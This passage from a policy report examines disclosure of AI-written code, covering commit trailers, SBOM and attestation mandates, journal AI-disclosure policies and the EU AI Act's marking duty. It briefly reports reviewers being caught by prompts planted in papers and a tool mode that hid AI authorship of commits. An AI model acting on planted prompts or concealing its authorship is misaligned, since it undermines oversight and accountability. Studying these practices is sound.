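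The argument is weaker when someone needs to find where else the fault might be. Suppose Ben's company made 20,000 commits while it was using model-4.1, and the model wrote 1,200 of them. At ten minutes a commit, Ben could check the model's commits in 200 hours, while checking all of them would take more than 3,300. If developers had removed half the trailers, he would find 600 of the model's commits but couldn't tell from Git which of the other 19,400 were also written by the model. Knowing that each commit has an accountable author would not help him narrow the search.

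This benefit is easier to argue for than to show in practice. Rekt and Protos describe no search by Moonwell for other code that Claude had co-written, although the contributor had made over 1,000 commits in the week of the incident. So far, the clearest users of markers after a failure have been researchers counting vulnerabilities across many projects. Still, a model's maker can correct a recurring mistake only if someone notices that it comes from the same model, and no one can tell that from the author's name on each commit.

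The effect of removing a marker also depends on who removes it and whether another record remains. A company that strips trailers from its public commits but keeps its session records can still run Ben's search on its own code. Everyone else loses the information, as happened with the commits that Anthropic's undercover mode covered. If a contributor deletes a trailer and keeps no log, the project loses the information too. In both cases, the longer search falls to whoever maintains the code when the fault appears, not to the person who removed the marker. Other users of the same model are also affected, because they never learn that they should look for similar faults in their own code.

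## What software bill of materials and attestation mandates show

When someone finds a flaw in a shared software library, each company has to find out which of its products contain that library. Since 2021 governments have promoted, and sometimes required, the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a program's components that makes this search easier. US agencies also had to collect statements, called attestations, from suppliers about how they develop software. These mandates are the closest precedents for a law on disclosing AI-written code, because both oblige a supplier to reveal something about its software that a buyer can't easily see.

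### What an SBOM contains

An SBOM is a list of ingredients for software, in the words of *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with 17 partner organisations. Here is a shortened, invented SBOM for Dana's billing program in CycloneDX, which is one of the two common formats, along with SPDX.

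```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": { "component": {
    "type": "application", "bom-ref": "billing",
    "name": "billing", "version": "4.2.0" } },
  "components": [
    { "type": "library", "bom-ref": "pdf",
      "name": "example-pdf", "version": "3.1.0",
      "purl": "pkg:npm/example-pdf@3.1.0" },
    { "type": "library", "bom-ref": "currency",
      "name": "example-currency", "version": "2.0.4",
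      "purl": "pkg:npm/example-currency@2.0.4" },
    { "type": "library", "bom-ref": "zip",
      "name": "example-zip", "version": "1.3.2",
      "purl": "pkg:npm/example-zip@1.3.2" }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "billing", "dependsOn": ["pdf", "currency"] },
    { "ref": "pdf", "dependsOn": ["zip"] }
  ]
}
```

The `purl`, or package URL, identifies a package and its version in a form that software can look up in a vulnerability database. The last part shows how the components are connected. Dana's team chose the program's top-level dependencies, the PDF and currency libraries. The compression library, `example-zip`, came with the PDF library, and Dana may never have heard of it.

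Suppose someone reports a flaw in `example-zip` 1.3.2. A company with SBOMs for all 300 of its products can search them to find the billing program that uses that version and rule out products that don't. CISA expects SBOM recipients to be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if the SBOM doesn't list the component. That inference requires a complete list, and nobody can similarly infer from a missing AI marker that AI didn't write the code.

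Dana's rounding function does not appear in the SBOM because it is part of the billing program. If her agent had copied a function out of a public library, the SBOM would probably omit that too. CISA advises suppliers to list copied code as a separate component, but somebody first has to notice the copying. If an agent writes its own replacement for a small library, the SBOM gets shorter, but the program is not necessarily safer.

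### The US requirements and their withdrawal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network-management product. The order brought software bills of materials (SBOMs) into federal software purchasing. Two months later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published the minimum elements of an SBOM. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) lists its seven data fields: supplier name, component name, version, another unique identifier, relationship to other components, the SBOM's author, and the time the SBOM was created. Suppliers had to cover only top-level dependencies, which was about all the tools of the time could handle.

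The order also led the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to issue memorandum M-22-18, which told agencies to obtain self-attestations from software producers. Each producer attested that it followed secure development practices from a framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CISA wrote a standard form for the attestation, and agencies needed the completed form before using certain third-party software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Agencies across the government adopted the process in 2024.

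The Biden administration had planned to have federal procurement regulations require agencies to collect the attestation form, but the Trump administration retracted that plan, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On 23 January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) rescinded the attestation mandate, M-22-18, and a companion memorandum. Agencies may still use the form, and they may write contracts that entitle them to an SBOM on request, but they don't have to do either. They must still keep an inventory of their own software and hardware.

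OMB called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also objected that the process ignored insecure hardware. It gave no figures for the cost or for the lack of results. Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that his group did not find the attestation especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme would already meet the requirements and have the evidence. His main concern was that the form covered too few of NIST's practices. Lipner's argument is reasonable for large software companies but less informative about small suppliers, which are more likely to lack such a programme.

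Withdrawing the common form may also create work. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government, since each agency can now ask for something different. Some buyers already set their own requirements. Contractors seeking work on Golden Dome, the US missile-defence programme, will need detailed bills of materials for their whole supply chain, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025).

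Meanwhile CISA published a draft of more detailed SBOM guidance in August 2025 and the final version on 29 July 2026, which raised the number of recommended data fields from seven to 17. The additions include a licence, a cryptographic hash of each component, the tool that made the SBOM, and the author's signature. An SBOM should now also cover every component, including those that came with other components. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out that the new elements create no legal duty. Agencies had gained the freedom not to ask for an SBOM six months before the final guidance.

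### The European duty

The EU legislated an SBOM requirement in its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products "with digital elements", a category that includes most connected hardware and software. Manufacturers must include an SBOM in the technical documentation that shows regulators how a product complies, so the Act does not give every customer a copy. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, the same minimum the NTIA set in 2021.

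The Act came into force in December 2024. Manufacturers were due to start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities in September 2026. The SBOM duty applies from December 2027, so its results are still unknown. Standards bodies and toolmakers were given three years to prepare, and the duty is harder to withdraw than the US one, which OMB ended with a four-paragraph memo.

### How complete and accurate SBOMs are

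Recent studies have found that SBOM tools perform poorly. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six tools on 3,287 GitHub projects in October 2024 and again with newer versions a year later, generating 55,444 SBOMs. The tools agreed on only 7.84% to 12.77% of packages, depending on the programming language, and fewer than 20% of the licences they reported were accurate. A year of updates did not close these gaps, and newer versions of a tool often gave different results from earlier ones. When a customer sees an SBOM change, the cause may therefore be the tool and not the software.

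To explain such disagreements, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the output of three popular tools with lockfiles, which record the exact version of every package a project installs. For 2,050 JavaScript projects, cdxgen found 98.72% of the packages on average, Syft 43.78% and Trivy 32.71%. For 1,276 Rust projects, all three found at least 83%.

Most of the JavaScript difference comes from what counts as a component. Developers use some packages only to write or test a program and do not ship them to customers. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program needs and none of the 4,930 that only its developers use. Its SBOM is complete if developers' packages don't count as components and 31% complete if they do. Both definitions are defensible, since customers care mainly about what runs, but attackers also target developers' tools.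 Syft does not apply either definition consistently, because it includes developers' packages for projects that use certain other package managers.

Prado and colleagues conclude that better programming cannot fix many of these differences. The SPDX and CycloneDX standards specify how to describe a component but do not define precisely which components to include. If a law requires an SBOM without defining this, whoever chooses the tool in effect decides which components are listed.

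The tools also fail in ways that a reader of the SBOM cannot see, because an empty or shortened list looks the same as an accurate list for a simple program. When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. cdxgen skipped any lockfile in a folder named `examples`.

Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 10,000 SBOMs that GitHub generated for projects it hosts. None met the NTIA's 2021 minimum elements, because none named the supplier of any component. Most other fields were nearly always present, but only 29.9% of the Python SBOMs and 41.4% of the Java ones gave a version for every top-level dependency.

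A field can be present but wrong, so Bhuiyan and colleagues also worked out the actual components of 600 of the projects. The table shows the average share of those components that each tool found.

| Tool | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

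No tool was best in every case. GitHub's low score for Java partly reflects a deliberate choice to leave out a library's dependencies when it doesn't know the library's version. Its Python SBOMs also listed many packages that did not belong, and on average only 33.7% of the entries matched the real components.

Extra or vague SBOM entries waste the time of people who have to act on them. Bhuiyan and colleagues searched a vulnerability database for the Python package `setuptools`. The search returned two vulnerabilities for the exact version, 77.0.3, but six when they gave no version, and the user would have to work out which applied. GitHub's SBOMs led to the most reported vulnerabilities in almost every language, but some of those reports resulted from missing versions.

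For free tools, the 2026 measurements don't support CISA's claim that tools have improved so much that recipients can now expect accurate data. CISA gave this as its reason for dropping a 2021 element about tolerating mistakes. The measurements are less informative about the SBOMs that suppliers give customers, because the researchers generated all of theirs from public source code. A supplier that makes an SBOM while building its product knows what went in and could produce a more accurate one.

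### Adoption, use and cost

Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were implementing SBOMs or planning to. The figure does not separate these two groups or show whether anyone consulted an SBOM. CISA asserts that organisations with SBOMs respond significantly faster to new vulnerabilities, but gives no measurement. Bhuiyan and colleagues show that SBOMs can be matched to known vulnerabilities, which is a necessary step, but they did not study buyers doing this.

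The evidence on cost is just as thin. OMB and Lipner disagree about the burden of the attestation form, and neither gives an estimate in hours or dollars. Making an SBOM with a free tool costs little, but correcting a poor one takes expert time, and the measurements suggest that many need correcting.

Five years after the executive order, there is better evidence about the records' quality than about their benefits. OMB could call the process unproven partly because the government had imposed it without publishing a test of whether it worked. Anyone who requires disclosure of AI-written code could avoid this problem by deciding in advance what to measure, such as how often investigators open the records and whether the records shorten their searches.

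### What the formats can say about AI

SBOM formats can already record AI, but mainly AI models that are part of a product. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), the current CycloneDX standard, covers machine learning models along with software and hardware. If Dana's billing program contained a model that reads scanned invoices, the SBOM could list the model like any other component, but that entry would not record that an agent wrote the rounding function.

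CycloneDX has not announced a dedicated field for AI authorship. Version 1.7 introduced citations, but CycloneDX describes them as showing where the information in the SBOM came from, not who wrote the software. Since version 1.5, the format has had a "formulation" section for describing how components were created, tested and deployed. A supplier could record there that an agent wrote a component.

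CycloneDX planned to release its next version, 2.0, in autumn 2026 and says it will record what a coding agent may do, which tools it may use and where a person must approve its work. These details would help a security team supervise an agent but would not identify which lines the agent wrote.

SPDX comes closer because its version 3.0 has a property called `originatedBy`, which identifies where or from whom something came, according to a beta specification published by OMG, a standards body. The value must be an "agent", which in SPDX means any responsible party. A draft international standard by ISO/IEC lists `SoftwareAgent` as a type alongside `Person` and `Organization`. Dana's company could therefore name ExampleAgent as the origin of a file. SPDX can also describe part of a file, called a snippet, so the company could in principle do the same for the function alone.

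But these are general-purpose fields, and different suppliers might adapt different ones, so a customer's software would find the statement only if it was set up to check the right field. None of CISA's 17 fields records whether AI wrote the code. The nearest is "Component Producer", the organisation that created the component, which for the billing program is Dana's company whether a person or an AI wrote the code. CISA's guidance also briefly discusses AI, and the G7 countries published minimum elements for AI in May 2026, but both concern the components of AI systems.

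A separate attestation is a more natural place to record how software was made. In July 2026, TODO Group (2026), a network of companies' open-source offices, demonstrated an "AI-BOM" that records how an artifact was produced as well as what it contains. It builds on in-toto and SLSA, records the required human approvals and prevents anyone from merging their own work.

### Why AI authorship is harder to verify

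Researchers could measure errors in SBOMs because they had another way to find out what the software contained. Prado and colleagues compared SBOMs with lockfiles, and Bhuiyan and colleagues installed the packages and checked what they contained. Even a customer with only the finished program can use analysis tools to search it for components that the SBOM omits, as CISA suggests. Nothing like a lockfile exists for AI-written code. An agent's function and a person's function can be identical, and detectors make too many mistakes to establish who wrote the code.

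| | A library in an SBOM | AI authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the software | Package files, lockfiles, recognisable compiled code | None that is reliable |
| Creating the record years later | Usually possible | Possible only if logs or markers survive |
| Two products with the same entry | Contain the same code | Contain different code by the same model |
| Checking an entry for known flaws | Look it up in a vulnerability database | Search for similar mistakes by hand |

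The supplier field shows how difficult this kind of information is to record even for ordinary components. A component's files do not always show who made it, and supplier is the only one of the 2021 fields that GitHub, cdxgen, Syft and Trivy all left blank in their SBOMs. The name was also ambiguous, because a supplier could be the developer or a distributor. CISA replaced it with "Component Producer" in 2026 and acknowledges that some ambiguity remains. The maintainers of the SPDX format had objected that the draft wording was ambiguous and asked CISA to keep "supplier" (SPDX, 2025). Since five years of work has not settled how to identify a library's maker, a field recording who wrote a function will need a very clear definition.

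The federal attestation form is a better precedent than the SBOM in one respect. Like a disclosure of AI use, it concerned how people worked, which a buyer can't determine by examining the product. The government had to rely on the producer's word, the legal risk of a false statement, and whatever evidence the producer had kept.

### What carries over to disclosure of AI-written code

A machine-readable format is worth copying, because a buyer with hundreds of suppliers cannot read hundreds of differently worded statements. Agreeing on what to report is harder than agreeing on a format. SBOM standards had well-defined fields, but tools still disagreed about which packages to list. A disclosure rule for suppliers therefore needs a threshold as definite as the model rule's, and must say whether test code and scripts that never reach customers count. Otherwise two suppliers that use AI in the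 same way could report 10% and 60%.

The rule should also let suppliers answer "unknown". CISA now asks the author of an SBOM to state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. Dana's company may have no idea whether AI helped with a module from 2023, in which case "unknown" would be more accurate than "no", though less reassuring. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", the company will probably answer "no", and the customer will assume it checked.

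It is also useful for a software bill of materials to record how the supplier identified each component. The tool cdxgen assigns a confidence of 0.25 to a component it infers from a file's name and 1.0 to one it reads from a lockfile. CycloneDX 2.0 would attach the method, the evidence and the responsible party to each claim. An AI disclosure could likewise record whether it is based on an agent's log, a commit trailer or a developer's recollection.

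Large buyers can require disclosure without waiting for a law, as the federal government did with its attestation form and the Golden Dome program is doing with bills of materials. They can limit the requirement to software whose failure would be serious. The US experience suggests that buyers should agree on one form, even if each decides separately when to use it, so that suppliers don't have to answer the same question in several ways. It also shows that relying on purchasing policy is risky, because a new administration can reverse it quickly.

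Phasing in a duty to disclose AI authorship also makes sense, but it has to work differently than it did for SBOMs. The NTIA started with top-level dependencies, and CISA extended the coverage once tools had improved. A supplier can make an SBOM today for a program it released ten years ago, as long as it still has the code. It can't go back and record which parts an agent wrote if nobody kept the logs. More time doesn't help when the information has no source, as the empty supplier field shows. The duty should therefore apply only to code written after a fixed date, and suppliers need to start keeping records before then.

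A customer who doubts an SBOM can scan the program to check it, but a customer who doubts a supplier's claim that it used no AI can only ask for the supplier's records. A mandate to disclose AI-written code would need to require suppliers to keep such records and let someone inspect them, which would make it more intrusive than an SBOM mandate. The federal attestations could have shown how honestly suppliers answer when buyers cannot check, but when OMB made the form optional, it did not report how many attestations had proved false.

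## What disclosure rules in scholarly publishing show

Journal editors have the same difficulty as the government's software buyers, because a finished manuscript doesn't show whether AI helped to write it. Since 2023 most leading journals have started asking authors to disclose AI use. Outsiders can read published papers, unlike the attestations, so researchers have been able to estimate how many authors comply.

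### The shared core

Within three months of ChatGPT's release, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, ruled out AI tools as authors because they can't take responsibility for the work (COPE, 2023). They also can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright licence, because they are not legal entities. The human authors are responsible for the whole manuscript, including any parts that AI produced, and must state which tool they used and how.

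The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, agrees on all of this. It added a section on AI to its recommendations in January (ICMJE, 2026). Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, reviewers and editors should also disclose which tool they used and for what purpose.

The Linux kernel's rule similarly separates the person who signs off from the tool named in `Assisted-by`. Claude Code's default trailer instead lists Claude as a co-author, a credit that COPE and ICMJE both forbid for AI tools in papers.

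### Different thresholds and places

If a researcher uses a chatbot only to correct the grammar of a finished paper, whether they must disclose it depends on where they submit the paper.

Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation from disclosure, but not substantive changes to sentence structure. Springer Nature's older policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, exempted "AI assisted copy editing", but its current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* tells authors to declare it. The 2027 call for papers for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, exempts minor corrections to the authors' own text. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* describes grammar correction as generally acceptable, which doesn't necessarily exempt it from disclosure.

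| Body | Where authors disclose | Correcting grammar only |
|---|---|---|
| COPE | Methods or a similar section | No stated exemption |
| ICMJE | Cover letter and the paper | No stated exemption |
| Elsevier | Separate declaration in the paper | Exempt |
| Springer Nature | Declaration at the end of the paper | Declare if it counts as AI-assisted copy editing |
| STOC 2027 | In the paper | Exempt |

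Elsevier and Springer Nature distinguish using AI for writing from using it for research. Authors report research use in the Methods section, where Elsevier asks for enough detail for others to reproduce the work. Elsevier counts AI-written research code as research use, so authors must describe it in detail, and the code must meet the same standards of validity and reproducibility as any other. If AI only formatted the code for presentation, a line in the general declaration is enough.

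Elsevier also advises authors to keep a separate record of the tool and model they used, the prompts and outputs, and evidence of their own editing, and to provide it if an editor asks. This resembles the split between a public trailer and a private session record, except that authors have to keep the private record by hand.

The rules are still changing. Elsevier announced its current rules on 18 August 2026 in *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026), and the medical journal JAMA updated its guidance the same month, according to RheumNow (2026). FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, prohibited authors from using language models to generate text for its 2026 edition. For 2027 it will accept generated content if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for it, so an author who used a model to draft a paragraph can admit it without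 losing the paper. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains the new rule and describes it as a move towards the authorship policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the society behind the conference.

Rules can differ even within one conference. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the 2026 position paper track had a different AI policy from the main programme, and authors were responsible for knowing which applied.

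STM, a publishers' association, is working with COPE, the International Science Council and the Global Young Academy on a single standard for disclosing AI use, a project it announced in *Global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research*. The second of three rounds of consultation ran from July to October 2026 (World Conference on Research Integrity, 2026). Until the partners finish, a researcher who moves a paper from an Elsevier journal to a Springer Nature one may have to declare AI help that Elsevier did not ask about.

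### How many authors disclose

The largest study of compliance is *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025). He and Bu collected the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. One language model classified the policies, a second checked the results, and people settled the disagreements. Of these journals, 3,556 (70%) required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could find, 27 banned AI, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more had adopted a disclosure rule, bringing the share to about 85%.

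He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that AI had helped with the writing, and found them in 76 (0.1%). The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. They also used word patterns to estimate how much of the text came from AI, and for that quarter the estimate was about 40 times the disclosure rate.

The 40 to 1 ratio doesn't measure how many people broke a rule, because it rests on an estimate for the papers as a group. He and Bu's method also can't separate text that a model drafted from text it only polished, and some journals don't require authors to declare polishing. He and Bu don't know when each journal adopted its policy, so some of the papers may predate it.

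The 0.1% may be too low as well. He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments sections, so they could have missed those in a separate section, where Elsevier wants them. But the gap between disclosure and estimated AI use is too large for a faulty search to explain. Even if they missed nine out of ten disclosures, the rate in early 2025 would have been about 4%, against an estimated AI share of roughly 17%.

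Journals' AI policies seem to have made little difference. Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures were in journals with an AI policy, close to those journals' share of all journals in the study. AI text also increased about equally fast in journals with and without a policy. He and Bu describe this as a failure in their title, but they concede that the policies, most of which permit AI, may really aim to regulate its use rather than prevent it.

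Medical journals have reported higher rates. According to *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), two research letters found that 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed AI use in manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network and BMJ journals, and the true figures are probably higher. The most common disclosed use at the JAMA Network journals was correcting or refining language (68%). ICMJE wants journals to ask authors about AI use at submission, and a direct question may prompt more disclosure than a policy page that authors have to find. This is only a plausible explanation for the higher rates, because the two sets of figures also come from different fields and count different things.

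Publishers can test disclosure more directly because they have both the manuscripts and the authors' declarations. The American Association for Cancer Research ran an AI detector on 7,177 manuscripts submitted to its journals in the first half of 2024. Enago, which sells editing services to researchers, cites the study as evidence of a wide gap between AI use and disclosure. Detectors are too unreliable to settle individual cases, but a publisher that knows how often its detector is wrong can still estimate how common AI use is across thousands of manuscripts.

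### Why authors stay silent

He and Bu suggest that many authors don't know the rules or can't tell how much AI use requires disclosure. Others may fear that a declaration will cast doubt on their originality or bias the reviewers, and experiments on disclosure penalties partly support that fear. These explanations are conjectures, since He and Bu did not ask any authors.

A letter to the editor, *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, questions whether scientists agree on which uses of AI in research are appropriate. Without such agreement, an author who discloses AI use can't predict whether the editor will read the disclosure as routine or as an admission of wrongdoing.

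The data scientist Stephen Turner argues in *I’m Skeptical of AI Disclosures* (2026) that disclosure rules mainly burden honest authors, who have to explain themselves while dishonest ones can leave the box unchecked. In Turner's view, disclosing AI help makes reviewers suspicious before they read the paper, and denying it makes them suspect a lie. Turner supports the first claim with a study in which readers rated creative writing lower if they believed AI had contributed, but acknowledges that it was not a study of peer review.

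Turner also expects the rules to become outdated, as a 1990s requirement to declare spellchecking would have. Once almost all writing involves some AI, readers will learn little from a yes-or-no answer. This is a good objection to yes-or-no forms, but it applies less to a record of which model did what, because models will continue to differ.

The computer scientist William Kretschmer draws the opposite conclusion for mathematics. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) proposes that journals and conferences urgently require detailed disclosure, and that academics treat it as part of their research and not as a chore. The essay opens with an example, which names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and states that a human did all the writing. It also lists what the model did, such as finding legal precedents, recalling words from their definitions and helping with the bibliography, so readers know which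 facts to check. Elsevier's suggested wording gives readers less information because it ends with the same assurance for everyone, that the authors reviewed the content and take full responsibility.

Turner and Kretschmer want different things from disclosure. Turner asks whether it helps an editor judge if the results support the conclusions, and it mostly doesn't. In Turner's classes, where students must disclose AI use, even accurate disclosures have not shown whether a student learned anything. Kretschmer is concerned with the integrity of a field in which readers need to know how a result was produced.

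### What editors do about undisclosed use

Editors' powers have grown faster than their ability to use them. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, failing to disclose AI use may require corrective action and may count as misconduct in some circumstances. According to Enago, COPE added undisclosed AI involvement to its grounds for retraction, the formal withdrawal of a published article, in August 2025. Those grounds also include fraud and identity theft, and they permit editors to retract a paper but don't oblige them to.

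Springer Nature treats undisclosed AI use differently depending on what the AI did. *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) prohibits using a language model to generate core research reasoning without disclosure, in the same list as fabricating data. Editors are to judge other cases in proportion to the risk and refer serious ones to the publisher. This is more sensible than a single penalty, because failing to disclose AI copy editing does much less harm than failing to disclose that AI generated the argument.

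Some publishers can also ask for evidence. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* reserves the right to ask authors who use AI for their prompts and outputs. Editors who rely on declarations to identify these authors will ask only those who disclosed. Such requests therefore make honesty more burdensome unless editors also send them to a random sample of authors.

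Conferences have acted more forcefully. NeurIPS warned that authors and reviewers who broke their commitments on AI in the position paper track could have their submissions rejected without review. In 2026 another machine-learning conference, ICML, rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of its submissions, for breaches of its rules on AI in reviewing. Researchers have caught hundreds of reviewers by planting prompts that leave a detectable mark in a review if a model wrote it. This method depends on controlling the text that goes into the model. A software project could plant a similar instruction in its contribution guide, but it would catch only agents that read the guide, not people who paste in generated code.

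The *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* no longer requires authors to disclose AI use in writing, according to Turner's account of an editorial by its editor-in-chief, Harlan Krumholz. Authors remain responsible for what they publish and must still report in the methods any AI they used to conduct the research.

### Asking authors to show that they understand

STOC's organisers took on a problem that disclosure can't solve, since an author could disclose everything and still be unable to explain the proof. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools now let people produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding them, and that such authors could not answer basic questions at the conference.

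STOC 2027 lets authors, reviewers and committee members use AI. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the problem, why it matters, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties the authors overcame. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides or edit the recording, but a human author has to give the talk. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

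STOC still requires authors to disclose substantive AI use, and its organisers suggest that every paper include an "AI methodology" paragraph, even if it only states that the authors used no AI.

The video has an advantage over a declaration because the committee can judge it without finding out how the authors produced the paper. An author who used AI heavily but understands the result should still be able to pass. But the authors record the talk in advance, so nobody can interrupt with a question, and a speaker could rehearse a script that a model wrote. The examination of programming students at Bar-Ilan University was more demanding in this respect because the examiner asked about particular lines of each student's own code.

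Watching the videos also takes time. STOC's public list of submissions has 1,665 papers, about twice the usual 800 and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers had thought reasonable to expect. At 25 minutes each, watching every video once would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. The organisers call the policies experiments, and authors won't hear the committee's decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the videos help.

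It is also unclear how much of a paper each author must understand. In *AI-generated conference submissions*, a thread on a mailing list for researchers, one participant asked whether two students may submit a joint paper if the corresponding author hasn't fully understood the other's part, and if so, why a paper partly written by an AI should be different. Another participant, whom hendrik quotes, answered that co-authors understand a paper collectively as long as at least one of them understands each part, and that an AI can't take responsibility. The same test works for a software team. Nobody understands a whole billing program, but someone should be able to explain each function. If Dana only skimmed the agent's code, there may be no one who can explain it.

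### What carries over to code

Disclosure in publishing has the most support when AI is used in the research itself, and AI-written code belongs in that category. Krumholz dropped declarations about AI use in writing but kept the duty to report AI use in research, and Elsevier treats AI-written research code as research. AI can polish a paper's sentences without affecting the result, but a program's code produces the result. The argument that AI is only a writing aid therefore applies to commit messages and comments but not to a rounding function.

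An editor can also hold back a paper until its authors answer a disclosure question. Maintainers and company reviewers can hold back code in the same way, so the merge is the best place to make the question compulsory. The publishing figures suggest that posting a policy and waiting for people to disclose achieves very little. But a journal is independent of its authors' institutions, while a company's reviewers work for the company. When a business writes software for its own use, no outsider is in a position to ask.

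A paper has a fixed list of authors and rarely changes after publication, so one declaration can cover it permanently. Many people change a program over many years, and some of them leave the project. A single declaration that "AI helped to write this software" would soon be true of almost every product and would not help anyone find a fault. A useful disclosure has to apply to each change, as a commit trailer does.

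This is also why demonstrated understanding can't fully replace a record. If Dana can explain her function on the day she submits it, her reviewer has good reason to trust that she checked it. But her explanation won't help Ben trace the model a year later, so the team still needs the trailer and the session record.

Disclosure matters less as a sign of quality when the work can be tested. A reviewer can run a program on new inputs, while a referee can rarely repeat a clinical trial and has to take more on the author's word. Someone who worries that AI-written code doesn't work should usually ask for better tests before asking for a declaration. However, tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, and in Dana's case those didn't include refunds.

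Companies often don't publish their code, so outside researchers can't check it for signs of undisclosed AI use as He and Bu did with journals. A journal can attach a retraction notice to a paper, but a faulty program keeps running on customers' machines, even after a notice, until someone finds and replaces the bad code.

Disclosure is easier in software because the tool can do it. An author usually has to remember months of AI use and write it up just before submission, whereas a coding agent can add the model's name to each commit as it works. In the December sample of public pull requests on GitHub, 17.8% carried a visible sign of an agent, compared with the 0.43% of papers that had a declaration in early 2025. Neither figure is a compliance rate, and the dates are nearly two years apart, but most of the difference probably comes from the tools' defaults and not from programmers being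 more honest than scientists. Cornell Tech's students, who had to write their own credits, disclosed much less AI than they had used.

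## What the law requires now, and what a regulator could require

Editors and maintainers can set disclosure rules because they decide what to accept. A legislature can also bind people who never submit their work for acceptance, including the companies that make coding tools. So far, lawmakers have aimed labelling laws mainly at faked images and misleading text, and AI-written code is either not covered or a borderline case.

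### The EU's marking duty leaves out source code

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its second paragraph requires companies that provide generative AI to put a machine-readable mark on the images, video, audio and text it produces, and to give people a way to detect the mark.

Source code is text, so for a while it looked as if coding tools would have to mark it. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the marking duty, described software code as a specific type of AI-generated text and requested ideas on how to mark it.

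In July, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) excluded source code in any programming, scripting or configuration language from the transparency duty, along with comments that form an integral part of the code. The Commission reasons that the duty exists to protect people from deception, so it does not extend to content that nobody is meant to interpret or act upon. That is a weak reason for excluding code, because reviewers read it. Source code also fits the Commission's own definition of text, which is a sequence of characters that humans can read and interpret.

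The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret Article 50 differently. Until it does, a toolmaker that leaves code unmarked faces little legal risk, since national authorities will probably follow the guidelines closely, according to the law firm William Fry's *Part 1* (2026).

The exclusion probably doesn't cover everything a coding tool writes. William Fry and Conventus Law, commenting on the draft guidelines, thought separate documentation such as a README file would still need a mark. The final guidelines don't mention commit messages or pull request descriptions. A toolmaker could argue that a commit message is part of the code's context, but a regulator could answer that it is ordinary prose that people read and computers don't execute. The Commission also allows a narrow exemption for some business and industrial uses. According to William Fry, the output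 must be strictly technical and available only to a restricted group of professionals. That might cover Dana's private repository but is unlikely to cover a public pull request.

If commit messages do count as text, a trailer may not be a sufficient mark. Software can read it, but the Act also requires marks to be robust as far as is technically feasible, and Dana can delete a trailer with one command.

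Toolmakers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the finished code of practice, which is voluntary and adds no new duties. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). The companies behind Claude Code, Copilot and Codex have therefore promised to mark the prose their models write, but not the code.

Extending the marking duty to code would not help Ben much. The Commission does not require providers to keep a full history of where content came from and how it changed, so a mark could satisfy the law without naming the model version.

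### Agents that deal with people

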